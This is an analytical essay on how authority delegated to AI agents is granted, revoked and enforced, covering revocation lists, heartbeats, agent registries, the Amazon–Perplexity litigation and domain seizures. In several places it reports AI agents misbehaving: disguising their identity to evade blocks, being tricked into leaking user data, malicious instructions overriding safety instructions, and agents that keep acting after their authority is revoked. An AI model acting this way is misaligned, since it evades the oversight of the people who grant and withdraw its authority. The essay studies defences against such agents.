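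Many websites let a supplier decide which bots to admit. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, keeps a list of bots it has verified, and its customers can admit everything on that list. In August 2025 Cloudflare took Perplexity, an AI search company, off the list after accusing it of disguising its crawler to get into sites that had refused it. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused requests made for individual users with bulk collection and had blamed it for another company's traffic. Any site could overrule Cloudflare, but few are likely to have looked into the dispute. When thousands of sites follow one supplier's default, that supplier has something close to central authority over them.

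### When the user changes her mind

How a user withdraws an agent's authority depends on how she granted it. If a shop issued the agent a token, she can usually remove it in her account settings there. If she typed her password into the agent, she has to change the password and sign out every device. If her software issued the agent a signed credential, she needs a way to tell services that she has revoked it.

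The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, has a design for revoking credentials, called a status list. The issuer publishes a long row of ones and zeros, and each credential carries the list's address and its own position in the row. A shop that receives a credential downloads the list and looks up that position. A one means the issuer has revoked the credential. A separate list can mark suspensions, which the issuer can undo. The row has at least 131,072 positions, so the shop can download it without revealing which credential it is checking.

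In principle, this leaves the power to revoke with whoever granted the authority. But a list of that size is more practical for a company with many customers than for one person with three agents, so most people would have someone else keep it. If the agent's operator keeps the list, a user in a dispute with the operator has to trust it to record that she has withdrawn the agent's authority, so a company that does not run the agent would be safer.

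The shop also has to check the list at the right time. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu argue that a service should check an agent's authority when the agent acts, because a check at the start of a session may be out of date by the time the agent pays. They say a service that cannot complete the check should refuse the action, even during a network outage. They accept that a user may revoke the authority while the agent is using it, and want rules set in advance for whether such an action goes through.

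Refusing by default makes sense for a $50,000 payment to a supplier but may be too strict for a pair of shoes. If thousands of users kept their lists with the same company, an outage there would stop all their agents at once, a shared failure that decentralised authority is supposed to prevent. Shops could reasonably accept small orders during an outage and check them before dispatch.

### Orders placed after the withdrawal

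Suppose the agent has bought from the same shop three times, and the user has paid each time. On Monday she withdraws its authority, but a fault at the operator keeps it running, and on Wednesday it orders shoes for $115. Nobody has told the shop that the agent no longer has her authority. If the agent were a person, she would probably have to pay for the shoes.

An English court applied this rule in 1857, in *Summers v Solomon*. A man owned a jeweller's shop that his nephew managed. The nephew ordered stock from a supplier and the uncle paid for it. After leaving the job, the nephew ordered more jewellery in his uncle's name and made off with it. The court held the uncle liable because he had led the supplier to trust the nephew and had never told the supplier that the nephew had left.

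Lawyers call this apparent authority. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, explains that ending an agent's actual authority does not by itself end its apparent authority, which lasts as long as the other party can reasonably believe that the agent still has permission.

The rule does not apply directly to software, which is not a person. A court could still apply it by analogy, or treat the program as the user's tool and its order as her own. She would answer that a program running against her instructions is no longer her tool. The records might not settle that dispute. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that current protocols can show an agent's technical authorisation, but not whether anyone validly granted the legal authority behind it.

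Paying by credit card might not protect her. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but a purchase by someone with apparent authority does not count as unauthorised. In *Walker Bank v. Jones* (1983), Utah's supreme court held a woman liable for her estranged husband's charges even though she had told the bank she would no longer honour them. He still had a card with his own name on it, so the shops had good reason to trust him.

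The user therefore needs to notify the shops as well as the operator, and she may not know which shops her agent has used. Legislators could solve much of this problem by treating a published revocation as notice to every shop that accepts that kind of credential. A shop that did not check for revocations would then bear the loss, which seems fair because checking a list takes little effort and the user cannot write to every shop on the internet.

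### Who can write to a blockchain registry

A blockchain is a record that many computers copy and keep in agreement, so that none of them can alter it unnoticed. It appeals to people who want an agent registry that no one owns, but such a registry still needs a rule for who may change an entry.

Li, Cai and Bai (2026) include code for a registry of this kind in *Neuro-Symbolic Participation Governance for Verifiable AI Agents in Open Digital Twin Ecosystems*. They designed it for health care, where a clinic's agent might share data with a wearable-monitor company's agent and with an agent that simulates a patient's heart. The registry stores each agent's status, issuer and expiry date, along with digital fingerprints of its declared abilities and the rules it must follow. The full documents stay off the blockchain for privacy.

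Anyone can check the registry to see whether an agent is valid. An agent is valid if its status is active, its entry has not expired and its issuer is still on a list of authorised issuers. The code repeats this check whenever an agent asks for a role or adds to the shared log. Li and colleagues tested the system, mostly on a simulated blockchain, and found that it kept unauthorised agents out.

Only issuers on the list can change an entry, because the functions that register, suspend and revoke an agent all carry the condition "onlyAuthorizedIssuer". A patient cannot revoke an agent, and neither can a clinic that has just caught one stealing records, unless the clinic is itself an issuer. The clinic can refuse to deal with the agent, but it doesn't need a blockchain to do that.

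Whoever controls the list of issuers has the most power. If they remove a hospital, every agent it registered immediately fails the check, including the honest ones. The printed code does not show who may change the list. It also lets any authorised issuer overwrite an existing entry without checking who made it, so one hospital could replace another's entry with an expired one. A working version would need to prevent this.

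Li and colleagues call their system decentralised. Its storage is decentralised, but the power to revoke is closer to federated because it belongs to a group of approved institutions. That may well suit hospitals, which need to know who is vouching for whom. NANDA's looser scheme lets a receiving service choose which issuers to trust, and that choice decentralises authority more than the blockchain does.

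### Email blocklists

If every shop decides alone, each has to discover the same fraudster for itself. People who ran mail servers had this problem with spam in the 1990s, and they solved much of it without a central authority.

Spamhaus, a non-profit organisation founded in 1998, publishes lists of internet addresses that send spam. When an unfamiliar machine tries to deliver a message, the mail server queries Spamhaus through the domain name system to check whether that machine's address is listed. If it is, the server can reject the message, put it in a spam folder or ignore the listing. Spamhaus cannot delete anyone's mail. It has influence because many people choose to consult it, and they can stop if its lists get worse.

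Shops could share a list of misbehaving agents in much the same way. A shop that received forged courier records could report the agent's key with the evidence, and others could refuse the agent that same day. Unlike a registry, the list could include unregistered agents, as long as shops could recognise them. It would work better if it included operators' domains as well as keys, because operators can create new keys for free.

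People put on such a list sometimes contest it. e360 Insight, an email marketing company in Illinois, sued Spamhaus in 2006 for listing it as a spammer. Spamhaus, which was based in Britain, stopped defending the case and denied that the American court had power over it. The court ruled for e360 by default, awarded it $11,715,000 and ordered Spamhaus to take it off the list, but Spamhaus did not comply.

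e360 then asked the judge to have the name spamhaus.org suspended, either by its registrar or by ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system. In October 2006 the judge refused, because a suspension would also have stopped all of Spamhaus's lawful work. An appeals court threw out the damages and the order in 2007, although it let the finding of liability stand. The trial judge awarded $27,002 in 2010, and the appeals court cut that to $3 in 2011.

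Spamhaus survived, but the case lasted five years. A group of small shops might well remove an operator from their list rather than risk a similar lawsuit. The attempt to suspend Spamhaus's domain name also exposed a weak point, because mail servers sent their queries to that domain. Suspending it would have disabled the check for all of them, even though each had chosen independently to use it.

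Relying automatically on a list also has risks. ORDB, another email blocklist, closed in 2006, but some mail servers kept consulting it because their owners had chosen it years earlier and forgotten about it. In March 2008 ORDB started listing every address, and those servers rejected all their incoming mail.

### Amazon and Perplexity

In the cases so far, the agent has been a nuisance to the service and sometimes to the user. It is harder to decide who should prevail when a customer wants to use an agent that the shop refuses to serve. Amazon and Perplexity have been fighting over this since 2024. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop in the user's own Amazon account.

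| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Amazon objects to an earlier Perplexity feature that placed orders through accounts Perplexity managed; Perplexity agrees to stop |
| August 2025 | Amazon blocks Comet's assistant; according to Amazon, a new version gets around the block within 24 hours |
| 31 October 2025 | Amazon's lawyer demands that Perplexity stop |
| November 2025 | Amazon sues |
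| March 2026 | A trial judge orders Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts; an appeals court pauses the order on the day it is due to take effect |
| 4 August 2026 | The appeals court sets the order aside |
| 10 September 2026 | The appeals court leaves its ruling in place after Amazon asks it to reconsider |
| 20–21 September 2026 | Amazon blocks Meta's Muse assistant and files an amended complaint against Perplexity |

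Amazon's main complaint is that the assistant conceals its identity. In the October letter, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Kaba (2025) alleges that Comet passed itself off as Google Chrome. Browsers normally send websites a line of text, the user-agent string, that names the program. Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Kaba also cites reports that attackers could trick Comet into giving away a user's data.

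These are good reasons for a shop to want some control. Other complaints in the letter are commercial. Kaba objects that the assistant may not choose the best price and does not offer to add an item to an existing delivery. Customers can decide for themselves whether these things matter to them.

Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying in a blog post (quoted in Insurance Journal, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*, 2025). On appeal, it argued that Amazon wanted to stifle competition so that it could promote its own AI tools and "bombard" people with advertising (Atkins, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*, 2026). An agent that goes straight to the cheapest pair of shoes bypasses the sponsored listings.

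The trial judge, Maxine Chesney, sided with Amazon in March. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", according to Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. On that view, a user cannot let an agent into her own account if the shop objects, and the agent's maker may be breaking the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if the agent enters anyway.

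On appeal, the Ninth Circuit looked more closely at how the assistant works. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the steps. The browser runs on the user's computer and fetches the page from Amazon. The assistant sends a screenshot to Perplexity's servers, which reply with an instruction, such as where to click. The assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

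The judges concluded that the user gained access to Amazon, with the assistant's help. The Act applies to a person who gains access, and the court described the assistant as "a tool, not a person". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had made a similar point about the system in its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and others joined. The court praised EFF for explaining the system most clearly.

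The judges also worried about Amazon's customers. The Act is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits, so a ruling for Amazon could have exposed people to prosecution for using a browser feature. Courts read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. The court added that an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

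The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under the Act and a similar California law. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, emphasises that the court left open claims based on contract or other kinds of wrong. The ruling also depended on where the software ran. An agent that visits Amazon directly from its maker's servers would be a harder case, and Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid such connections.

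The ruling also did not give any agent a right to enter. Amazon can still block Comet if it can detect it. Under a footnote in the ruling, Amazon can also regulate access through its terms of service with users, which leaves it free to act against its own customers. According to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, Amazon had initially suspended customers' accounts before changing its mind. IAPP suggests that legal action against users may be the more appropriate remedy, since people are generally liable for what their agents do. That reasoning makes some sense, but acting against users would be a harsh way to settle a dispute between two companies.

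Amazon widened the dispute in September, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from its new assistant, Muse. People who sent Muse to shop on Amazon began to see a message that an unauthorised agent was breaking the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon gave security, privacy and transparency as its reasons for blocking Muse, according to Bishop's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (2026). Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse cannot see people's passwords or payment methods. Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

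The amended complaint against Perplexity relies on contract law, as does the block on Muse. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. Perplexity won because of how its system works, so a judge who accepted the accusation might see the case differently.

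Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is fair for a small shop, but Amazon's own Buy for Me feature makes purchases on other companies' websites. In January 2026, some independent retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking, and Amazon replied that they could opt out. Muse's users might wonder why Meta needed permission first when Amazon only offered retailers a way to opt out.

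A website's size also matters, because a user whose agent is blocked by a small shop can buy elsewhere. Amazon accounts for more than a third of online shopping in the United States, so its refusal can determine whether a shopping agent is worth having. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog carried McCarthy's article, observes that website owners need the power to keep attackers out but will claim more power than they need. Amazon should be able to block an agent immediately if it suspects an attack, but to keep the block in place, it should have to show that its own agents meet the same conditions.

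### The AI AGENT Act and the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a draft of the AI AGENT Act on 30 June 2026. The name stands for Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange and Nondiscriminatory Transfer, so Warner evidently had companies like Amazon in mind. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026) reports that the draft would create a federal registry of trusted agents and require agents to behave like fiduciaries, who must by law put their clients' interests first. A shopping agent, for example, would not be allowed to steer its user to a more expensive shoe because the seller paid a commission.

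The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would require hidden AI web crawlers to disclose their identity and their purpose for visiting a site, according to MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots* (2026). Crawlers usually collect pages in bulk, so whether the bill would cover an assistant buying a pair of shoes depends on how it defines "crawler."

Congress would do better to pass rules on access and disclosure together. If agents had to identify themselves but shops could refuse them for any reason, Amazon could much more easily keep out its competitors' agents. Shops would struggle to tell a customer's agent from a thief's if they had to admit agents that did not identify themselves.

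Warner has tried to combine access with registration before. His ACCESS Act, which he first introduced in 2019, would have made large social media companies let a user appoint an outside service to manage her account. The service would have had to register with the Federal Trade Commission, which could remove it for breaking its duties to the user. A social media company could have turned away a service that had not registered or that repeatedly helped with fraud or other malicious activity.

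Similar rules for shopping agents would give Perplexity a way into Amazon and give Amazon a clear basis for refusing a dishonest agent. They would also let an official at the federal registry do an agent much more damage than any one shop could, because an agent that lost its registration would lose its right of access to every large shop at once.

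## How fast a revocation takes effect

If a federal registry struck an agent off its list, the agent would keep its access at each shop until that shop found out. Exposure time, counted from the agent's first harmful act, is easiest to judge as a sum:

exposure time = time to detect + time to decide + time to distribute the decision + time until every service honours it

A revocation takes full effect only when the slowest service stops accepting the agent. If 99 shops refuse the agent within a minute but one accepts it until its token expires on Friday, the revocation isn't complete until Friday.

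In July 2026, the AI Security Institute took up to three days to notice what its agents were doing and less than an hour to stop them, so even instant revocation could have saved at most an hour. Each kind of authority tends to lose time at a different stage.

| Who decides | Detection | Decision | Distribution | Honouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | Often slow, because victims may notice first | Minutes, if it is willing | Very short inside its own systems | Until outside services reject the agent's tokens or the tokens expire |
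| A government (central) | Slow, because it depends on reports | Hours to weeks | One order to one company | Hours, if the company complies as Anthropic did in June |
| Registries (federated) | Faster, if shops pool their complaints | Up to the deadline in the common rules | Minutes to hours, through lists and copies of lists | Quick at services that check, never at the rest |
| Each service (decentralised) | Fast for harm to itself | Immediate | None, unless it shares its decision | Immediate at that service, never elsewhere |

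A federation adds a delay because its members keep copies of one another's records. In OpenAgenet, the Chinese network with a single root platform, a change of status may pass through a blockchain, the root platform, a program that indexes the blockchain, and the copies held by individual nodes. Xu therefore wants every answer about an agent to include the source of the status and the time it was last observed. A shop could then accept an hour-old answer for a shoe purchase but require a fresh one for a bank transfer.

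Software can sometimes greatly shorten detection and decision. *Optional Traps* (2026) tested a gateway, a program that admits or refuses requests, with a group of attacking agents and one legitimate agent. The gateway contained a fake credential as bait and revoked any agent that used it. In one run, it caught three attackers 39, 54 and 59 seconds after giving them the bait, and denied all 58 of their later requests while other agents kept their access. In another run, it revoked the legitimate agent, which had the correct key but used the "leaked" one it had found. Three captures are too few to establish a success rate, and bait catches only agents that use stray credentials, so it would not have caught the fraudster with the forged courier records.

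### Revocation lists and live checks

Web certificates offer decades of experience with distributing revocations and getting browsers to honour them. The oldest method is the revocation list, a signed file in which a certificate authority publishes the serial numbers of certificates it has revoked. A browser downloads the file and looks up the website's certificate in it. But authorities issue tens of millions of certificates a day, according to Mozilla's *CRLite*, so complete lists get large. A copy downloaded at nine in the morning also won't include a certificate revoked at ten.

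The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) was supposed to fix both problems. As the browser connects to a shop, it sends the authority the serial number of that one certificate and gets back a signed answer. This could cut distribution time to seconds, but industry rules let an authority reuse a signed answer for up to ten days, so the answer could be out of date.

The bigger problem was what to do when no answer came. A browser that cannot find out a certificate's status can treat it as invalid, which Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* calls "hard fail", or as valid, which it calls "soft fail". With hard fail, one broken server at a large authority would make millions of websites unreachable, so browsers mostly used soft fail for OCSP.

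Soft fail works well only when no one is attacking. A thief who has stolen an online shop's private key can use it only by getting between the shop and its customers, for example by controlling the Wi-Fi in a café. That position also lets the thief block the browser's OCSP query, and the browser accepts the certificate without an answer. The last term of the sum therefore has no limit in the attacks where revocation is needed most.

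A website could instead collect a recent OCSP answer and attach it to each connection, which is known as stapling. This saves the browser a query, but an impostor can leave the answer out, and too few websites attached one for browsers to require it.

### Why browsers now keep their own lists

Let's Encrypt turned off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025 and now publishes only revocation lists. Aas (2025) gave privacy as the main reason in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*. Each query revealed to the authority which website someone was visiting and from which internet address. Let's Encrypt did not keep these records, but noted that a government could legally compel an authority to do so.

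The service was also expensive to run. At its peak it handled 340 billion requests a month, according to daily.dev, a news site for developers. The CA/Browser Forum had voted in August 2023 to make OCSP optional, according to SegmentFault, another developer site.

The change was awkward for browsers that still relied on live checks. Ristić, who writes a newsletter on web encryption, suggested that the approaching deadline may have spurred Mozilla to finish a replacement called CRLite. Even so, a commenter on Mozilla's public bug tracker complained that Firefox was accepting revoked Let's Encrypt certificates because new certificates no longer came with an OCSP service to query.

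With CRLite, Mozilla collects the authorities' lists, compresses them and sends the result to every copy of Firefox. A list compressed this tightly would normally flag some good certificates by mistake, but authorities record their certificates in public logs, so Mozilla can find and correct those mistakes in advance. Mozilla says Firefox can store every revocation this way with about 300 kilobytes of updates a day. According to daily.dev, updates come every 12 hours, and Chrome's comparable list covers 1 per cent of revocations.

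Checking a certificate on one's own computer, as CRLite does, is also usually faster than contacting a server through OCSP. The blog Insufficient Coffee (2020) compared the two methods in January 2020 in Firefox Nightly, a test version of the browser. CRLite was faster in almost 99 per cent of checks. In half of the remaining cases, OCSP was faster by less than 40 milliseconds.

The lookup is fast, but a revocation can take half a day to reach the browser. Browsers accept this delay in exchange for privacy and a check that an attacker on the network cannot easily block. This is a good trade for websites, because a thief with a stolen key still has to intercept someone's traffic. Half a day is much too long for agents, because a stolen agent token usually works from anywhere, and a misbehaving agent doesn't need to steal one.

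The industry is also making certificates expire sooner. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum voted to reduce their maximum lifetime, which fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Let's Encrypt already offers certificates that last about six days, and the Forum's rules don't require such short-lived certificates to carry revocation information.

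Expiry has a big advantage over revocation because it works even when nobody notices a problem. If a thief steals a key and the shop never finds out, a 47-day certificate still stops working within 47 days. Expiry protects much less well against an agent that misbehaves under its own name, because its operator's software will renew the credential automatically until someone stops it.

### An agent that makes 200 calls an hour

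Suppose a registry revokes an agent that makes 200 calls an hour to various shops, slightly more than the average rate of the actions Hugging Face recovered from the July attack. Suppose also that it took two hours to detect the misbehavior and decide to revoke the agent, so it has already made 400 calls.

| How services find out | Longest delay | Further calls, at most | Total calls, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
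| They accept the agent's token until it expires after an hour | 60 minutes | 200 | 600 |
| They refresh a revocation list every 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 50 | 450 |
| They require a signal that lapses after 30 seconds (a "heartbeat") | 30 seconds | About 2 | About 402 |

On average, the agent would make about half as many further calls, since a revocation is as likely to come late in a token's life as early. Replacing the token with the list prevents up to 150 calls, and replacing the list with the heartbeat prevents up to 48 more. Noticing the agent 15 minutes earlier would prevent 50. For an agent this slow, money is probably better spent on detection than on the fastest possible revocation.

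A faster agent can make more calls before a revocation takes effect. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026), an engineer at Okta, notes that the number of calls after a revocation can reach the agent's speed multiplied by the lifetime of its token. Parakhin simulated an agent that makes 100 calls per unit of time and loses its permission at the start. It then made 6,000 calls with a token that lasted 60 units, 2,400 when it had to check its status every 23 units, and 500 when the revoking authority sent out a notice that took five units to arrive.

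Parakhin's preferred design limits the number of calls instead of the time. The agent gets a budget of 50 calls and then must apply for more. In the simulation, it made exactly 50 calls after the revocation. South suggested such limits in 2025. They add little overhead, since the agent renews its credential only once every 50 calls, and they work no matter how fast the agent is.

The results were the same in all ten runs because the simulated agent never varied its pace, so they confirm the arithmetic but provide no evidence about real systems. In another of Parakhin's scenarios, ten banking agents acted at a slow and irregular pace. The budget allowed an average of 32 unauthorised calls, against 30 for the expiring token and 15 for the notice. The token did well partly because it was close to expiry when the revocation came. Parakhin concedes that an attacker could use the budget on the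 most damaging calls. A budget of 50 calls limits a scraper quite well, but an agent that can transfer $50,000 can do serious harm with a single call.

### Stopping the sub-agents

Revoking an agent should also stop any sub-agents it has started, unless they have permission from someone else. If it doesn't, the expiry of their credentials limits how long they can continue. *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)* (Yakung, 2026), a draft for an internet standard, requires that a sub-agent's credential have narrower permissions than its parent's and expire no later. But if the user revokes the parent with 50 minutes left on both credentials, the sub-agent could carry on for 50 minutes at any service that checks only the expiry time.

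The obvious rule, revoking everything below the parent agent, can stop agents that others still need. Suppose a company's travel agent and expenses agent both use the same currency-conversion agent, which in turn uses an agent at a bank. If the company withdraws the travel agent's permission to use the converter, this rule stops the converter, and the expenses agent can no longer do its job. A rule that applies only within the company can leave agents running that should stop. If the company shuts down both the travel agent and the expenses agent, its systems may stop the converter but never reach the agent at the bank.

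*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) proposes revoking a single link, meaning one agent's delegation of authority to another. This should stop every agent that can no longer be reached from a trusted starting point by following valid links. In the example, the converter keeps its authority because it can still be reached through the expenses agent.

The rule was tested on 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, with 20 runs of each. In 320 cases, a shared agent had a second source of authority. Revoking everything below the withdrawn link always stopped that agent, while VERA always preserved it. In 880 other tests, authority that should have ended crossed from one organisation to another, and a revocation confined to the first organisation missed some of the affected agents every time. These uniform results follow largely from the shape of the graphs,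 and the repeated runs add no new shapes. The tests establish that both faults are real, but they don't measure how common the faults are among working agents.

Withdrawing two permissions at once creates a subtler problem. If the company withdraws both the travel agent's and the expenses agent's links to the converter, a system that checks each withdrawal separately will treat the other link as still valid and leave the converter running. Liu and colleagues found that, among randomly generated graphs, treating withdrawals separately missed at least one agent in about 21 per cent of cases. The problem matters more than this figure suggests, because a company is most likely to withdraw many permissions together in an emergency.

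VERA assumes that either source of authority is enough on its own, so a payment that needs two people's approval would require a different rule. VERA covers which agents should stop, but not how quickly the revocation reaches them.

### Heartbeats

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that starts 50 sub-agents to repair a company's software and then begins writing insecure code. The operator shuts the assistant down, but the sub-agents go on installing the bad code because their tokens last an hour.

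Under Deochake's scheme, the parent agent signs a short message, called a heartbeat, every 10 seconds. A sub-agent must attach a recent heartbeat whenever it identifies itself to a service. The service checks the signature without contacting anyone and refuses any heartbeat more than 30 seconds old by its own clock. When the operator shuts down the parent, the heartbeats stop and the sub-agents lose their access, even if no message can reach them. This is much like stapling on the web, except that the service always requires the heartbeat.

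The longest delay is the maximum age of a heartbeat, plus the interval between heartbeats, plus any error in the service's clock. With these settings and an accurate clock, the total is 40 seconds, and Deochake measured 39.2. If the clock is 30 seconds slow, the total rises to 70 seconds.

Deochake also tried the scheme, with shorter settings, on five agents that used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini model. After their parent shut down, agents with ordinary tokens made 175 more calls in about 45 seconds. Their tokens were still valid for almost an hour, long enough for roughly 14,000 calls at that rate. Agents with heartbeats made 48 calls in 12 seconds and none after that. In a larger test, shutting down the agent at the top of a four-level group of 49 stopped all the others within 16 seconds.

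The scheme also worked when an agent had instructions to ignore authentication errors. The agent kept trying, but the services rejected all ten of its attempts. Safety instructions inside the agent failed in the same test because the malicious instructions overrode them.

Deochake advertises a ninetyfold improvement by comparing 40 seconds with a one-hour token. Compared with the five-minute credentials that the paper also considers, the improvement is between sevenfold and eightfold. That is still worth having, but a company could achieve most of the reduction from an hour to 40 seconds just by issuing shorter-lived tokens.

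Heartbeats also depend on whoever sends them. If an intruder steals the parent's signing key, the intruder can keep producing valid heartbeats until every service rejects that key, which requires an ordinary revocation. An operator who doesn't want to stop can also keep sending heartbeats, as the group that Anthropic banned in 2025 would have done. To use the scheme against such an operator, a registry or a government would have to send the heartbeats itself.

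### If the heartbeat service fails

A registry that sent the heartbeats could stop any agent within 40 seconds by leaving that agent out of them. If the registry's service failed, every agent would stop within the same 40 seconds. Deochake acknowledges that this would be unacceptable for critical work.

A few lost heartbeat messages do little harm. In a simulation of 100 agents that lost one heartbeat in ten, services wrongly refused only 0.15 per cent of attempts, since an agent had to miss four heartbeats in a row before it lost access. An outage at the sender is worse because every agent misses the same heartbeats.

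Suppose the registry serves 10,000 agents like the one in the example, each making 200 calls an hour. A one-hour outage blocks 2 million calls, almost all of them legitimate. Using heartbeats instead of a list refreshed every 15 minutes prevents at most 48 calls per revoked agent, so the registry would have to revoke more than 40,000 agents to prevent as many calls as the outage blocked. But a harmful call usually does more damage than a delayed order for shoes. If it does a hundred times as much, the figure falls to about 400 revocations for every hour of outage. Heartbeats may well be worthwhile for agents that move money between banks, but they look like a bad choice for shopping agents.

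The registry could reduce wrongful refusals by sending each heartbeat over two separate channels. In Deochake's simulation, this cut them from 0.15 to 0.01 per cent when one message in ten was lost. The registry could also issue heartbeats in advance to cover planned maintenance, or services could allow a grace period, but both would let a revoked agent carry on for longer. A second channel therefore seems the better choice, although it helps little if the machine that signs the heartbeats fails.

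Accepting agents whenever the heartbeats stop would repeat the mistake of soft fail, because an attacker could get every revoked agent accepted again just by disabling the heartbeat service. A reasonable compromise is for services to allow small purchases for an hour during an outage but refuse large payments immediately.

### When a revocation arrives and the agent carries on

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes another way to avoid relying on every shop to keep track of revocations. Secure hardware holds the agent's keys, and each access token works only with the right key. When the company's login system revokes the agent, it signals the hardware to destroy the keys. The agent then cannot sign new requests, even to a shop that has not been told about the revocation. However, the signal still has to reach the hardware, and destroying the keys does not stop a request that a shop has already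 accepted.

A revocation signal can also arrive without having any effect. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides a revocation into six stages. The issuer records it, queues a notice and gets an acknowledgement from the receiving system. The receiving system then stores the notice, its gateways begin to refuse the agent, and finally the agent's calls stop having effects. A company that treats the acknowledgement as the end of the process overlooks the last three stages.

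To test the difference, they set up 16 cloud servers with two receiving systems, each responsible for four gateways. In each round they revoked an agent's authority and then replayed 225 calls, each of which would create a file or a database record if admitted. When all the connections worked, the gateways refused all 225. The researchers then blocked the connection between one receiving system and its four gateways. That system still acknowledged and stored the revocation, but its gateways admitted 112 calls, all of which took effect. Once the researchers restored the connection, the gateways refused every call again. They ran 30 rounds and repeated the experiment on a second set of servers, with identical results.

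The experiment shows that the sender could not tell a working revocation from a half-failed one by looking at the acknowledgements. It does not show how often revocations fail in practice, because the researchers had deliberately assigned the 112 calls, just under half, to the gateways they were going to isolate.

The experiments also included a live agent, which could change its plan when a call was refused. It attempted ten file and database tasks, twice under each condition, and its authority was revoked just after its first call. When the revocation reached the gateways, the agent made 31 further calls, and none of them succeeded. When the revocation didn't reach them, the agent made 344 calls, and 145 changed a file or a database. The agent was not very good at its tasks, completing only 4 of 60 attempts, but it still made changes that nobody had authorised.

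Sending the notice by more than one route reduces unauthorised calls but can require more messages. Liu and colleagues modelled ten methods across 1,000 gateways, with a fifth of the notices suppressed. Direct notices with an independent repair route let through fewer than one unauthorised call per gateway, compared with about 51 when gateways checked a log every 10 seconds. With half the notices suppressed, the repair route still let through fewer than two per gateway, but it exceeded the limit on messages that the researchers had set in advance. Their model of heartbeats also exceeded that limit, and it left no evidence of a revocation, so an operator whose agent lost access would not know whether somebody had revoked it or the network had failed.

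Queued work can still run even after a gateway starts refusing every new call. Zhu and Wang stopped such work with a barrier at the receiving end, which also held after a restart and against a second program working from out-of-date records. Their tests were a handful of runs on one machine with no outside companies involved, so they show where the barrier has to be but provide little evidence of how often companies leave it out.

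Delay at this stage can determine who bears the loss. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes software at each shop that receives a revocation, acknowledges it and refuses any deal under the revoked credential. The acknowledgement would be good evidence that the shop had notice, evidence that was missing when the user's agent ordered shoes after she had withdrawn its authority. If the shop's software acknowledged the revocation on Monday and its checkout still took the order on Wednesday, the shop should bear the loss.

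## Mistaken and abusive cut-offs

A registry that can stop an agent within 40 seconds can also stop the wrong one that quickly. Agents are too new for anyone to have a good record of such mistakes. Domain names provide better evidence, because governments, courts and companies have been switching them off for years and some of their mistakes are documented.

### How a domain name stops working

A complaint or a court order about a website goes to its registrar or registry, which can put a hold on the domain name. The registry then leaves the name out of the list it publishes, so browsers cannot look it up. Computers across the internet keep copies of recent lookup results for a while, so a mistaken hold takes time to undo.

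When the government seizes a domain name, the name keeps working but leads somewhere else. The papers accompanying the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Seizure Warrant* (2026) describe this process for two names, cfake.com and socfake.com. Whoever receives the order must carry it out quickly and must not unreasonably obstruct it. The government then replaces the website with a notice that displays law enforcement emblems. Because the law enforcement agent applied under seal, the owner would normally first learn of the seizure from that notice.

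One domain name can also cover thousands of unrelated websites. The owner of example.com can give alice.example.com to one person and bob.example.com to another without telling the registry, whose list contains only example.com. If Bob spreads malware, the owner can delete Bob's address alone, but the registry can only switch off all of example.com, including Alice's site. Similarly, if an operator signs for thousands of agents with a single key, blocking that key to stop one agent also cuts off the operator's honest users.

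### Seizing a name that thousands of people share

On the night of 11 February 2011, thousands of ordinary websites began showing a notice that the US government had seized them, with a warning about the penalties for child pornography. TorrentFreak, a news site about file-sharing and copyright, put the number at 84,000, most of them personal or small-business sites. Their addresses all ended in mooo.com, a domain shared by users of a free service called FreeDNS.

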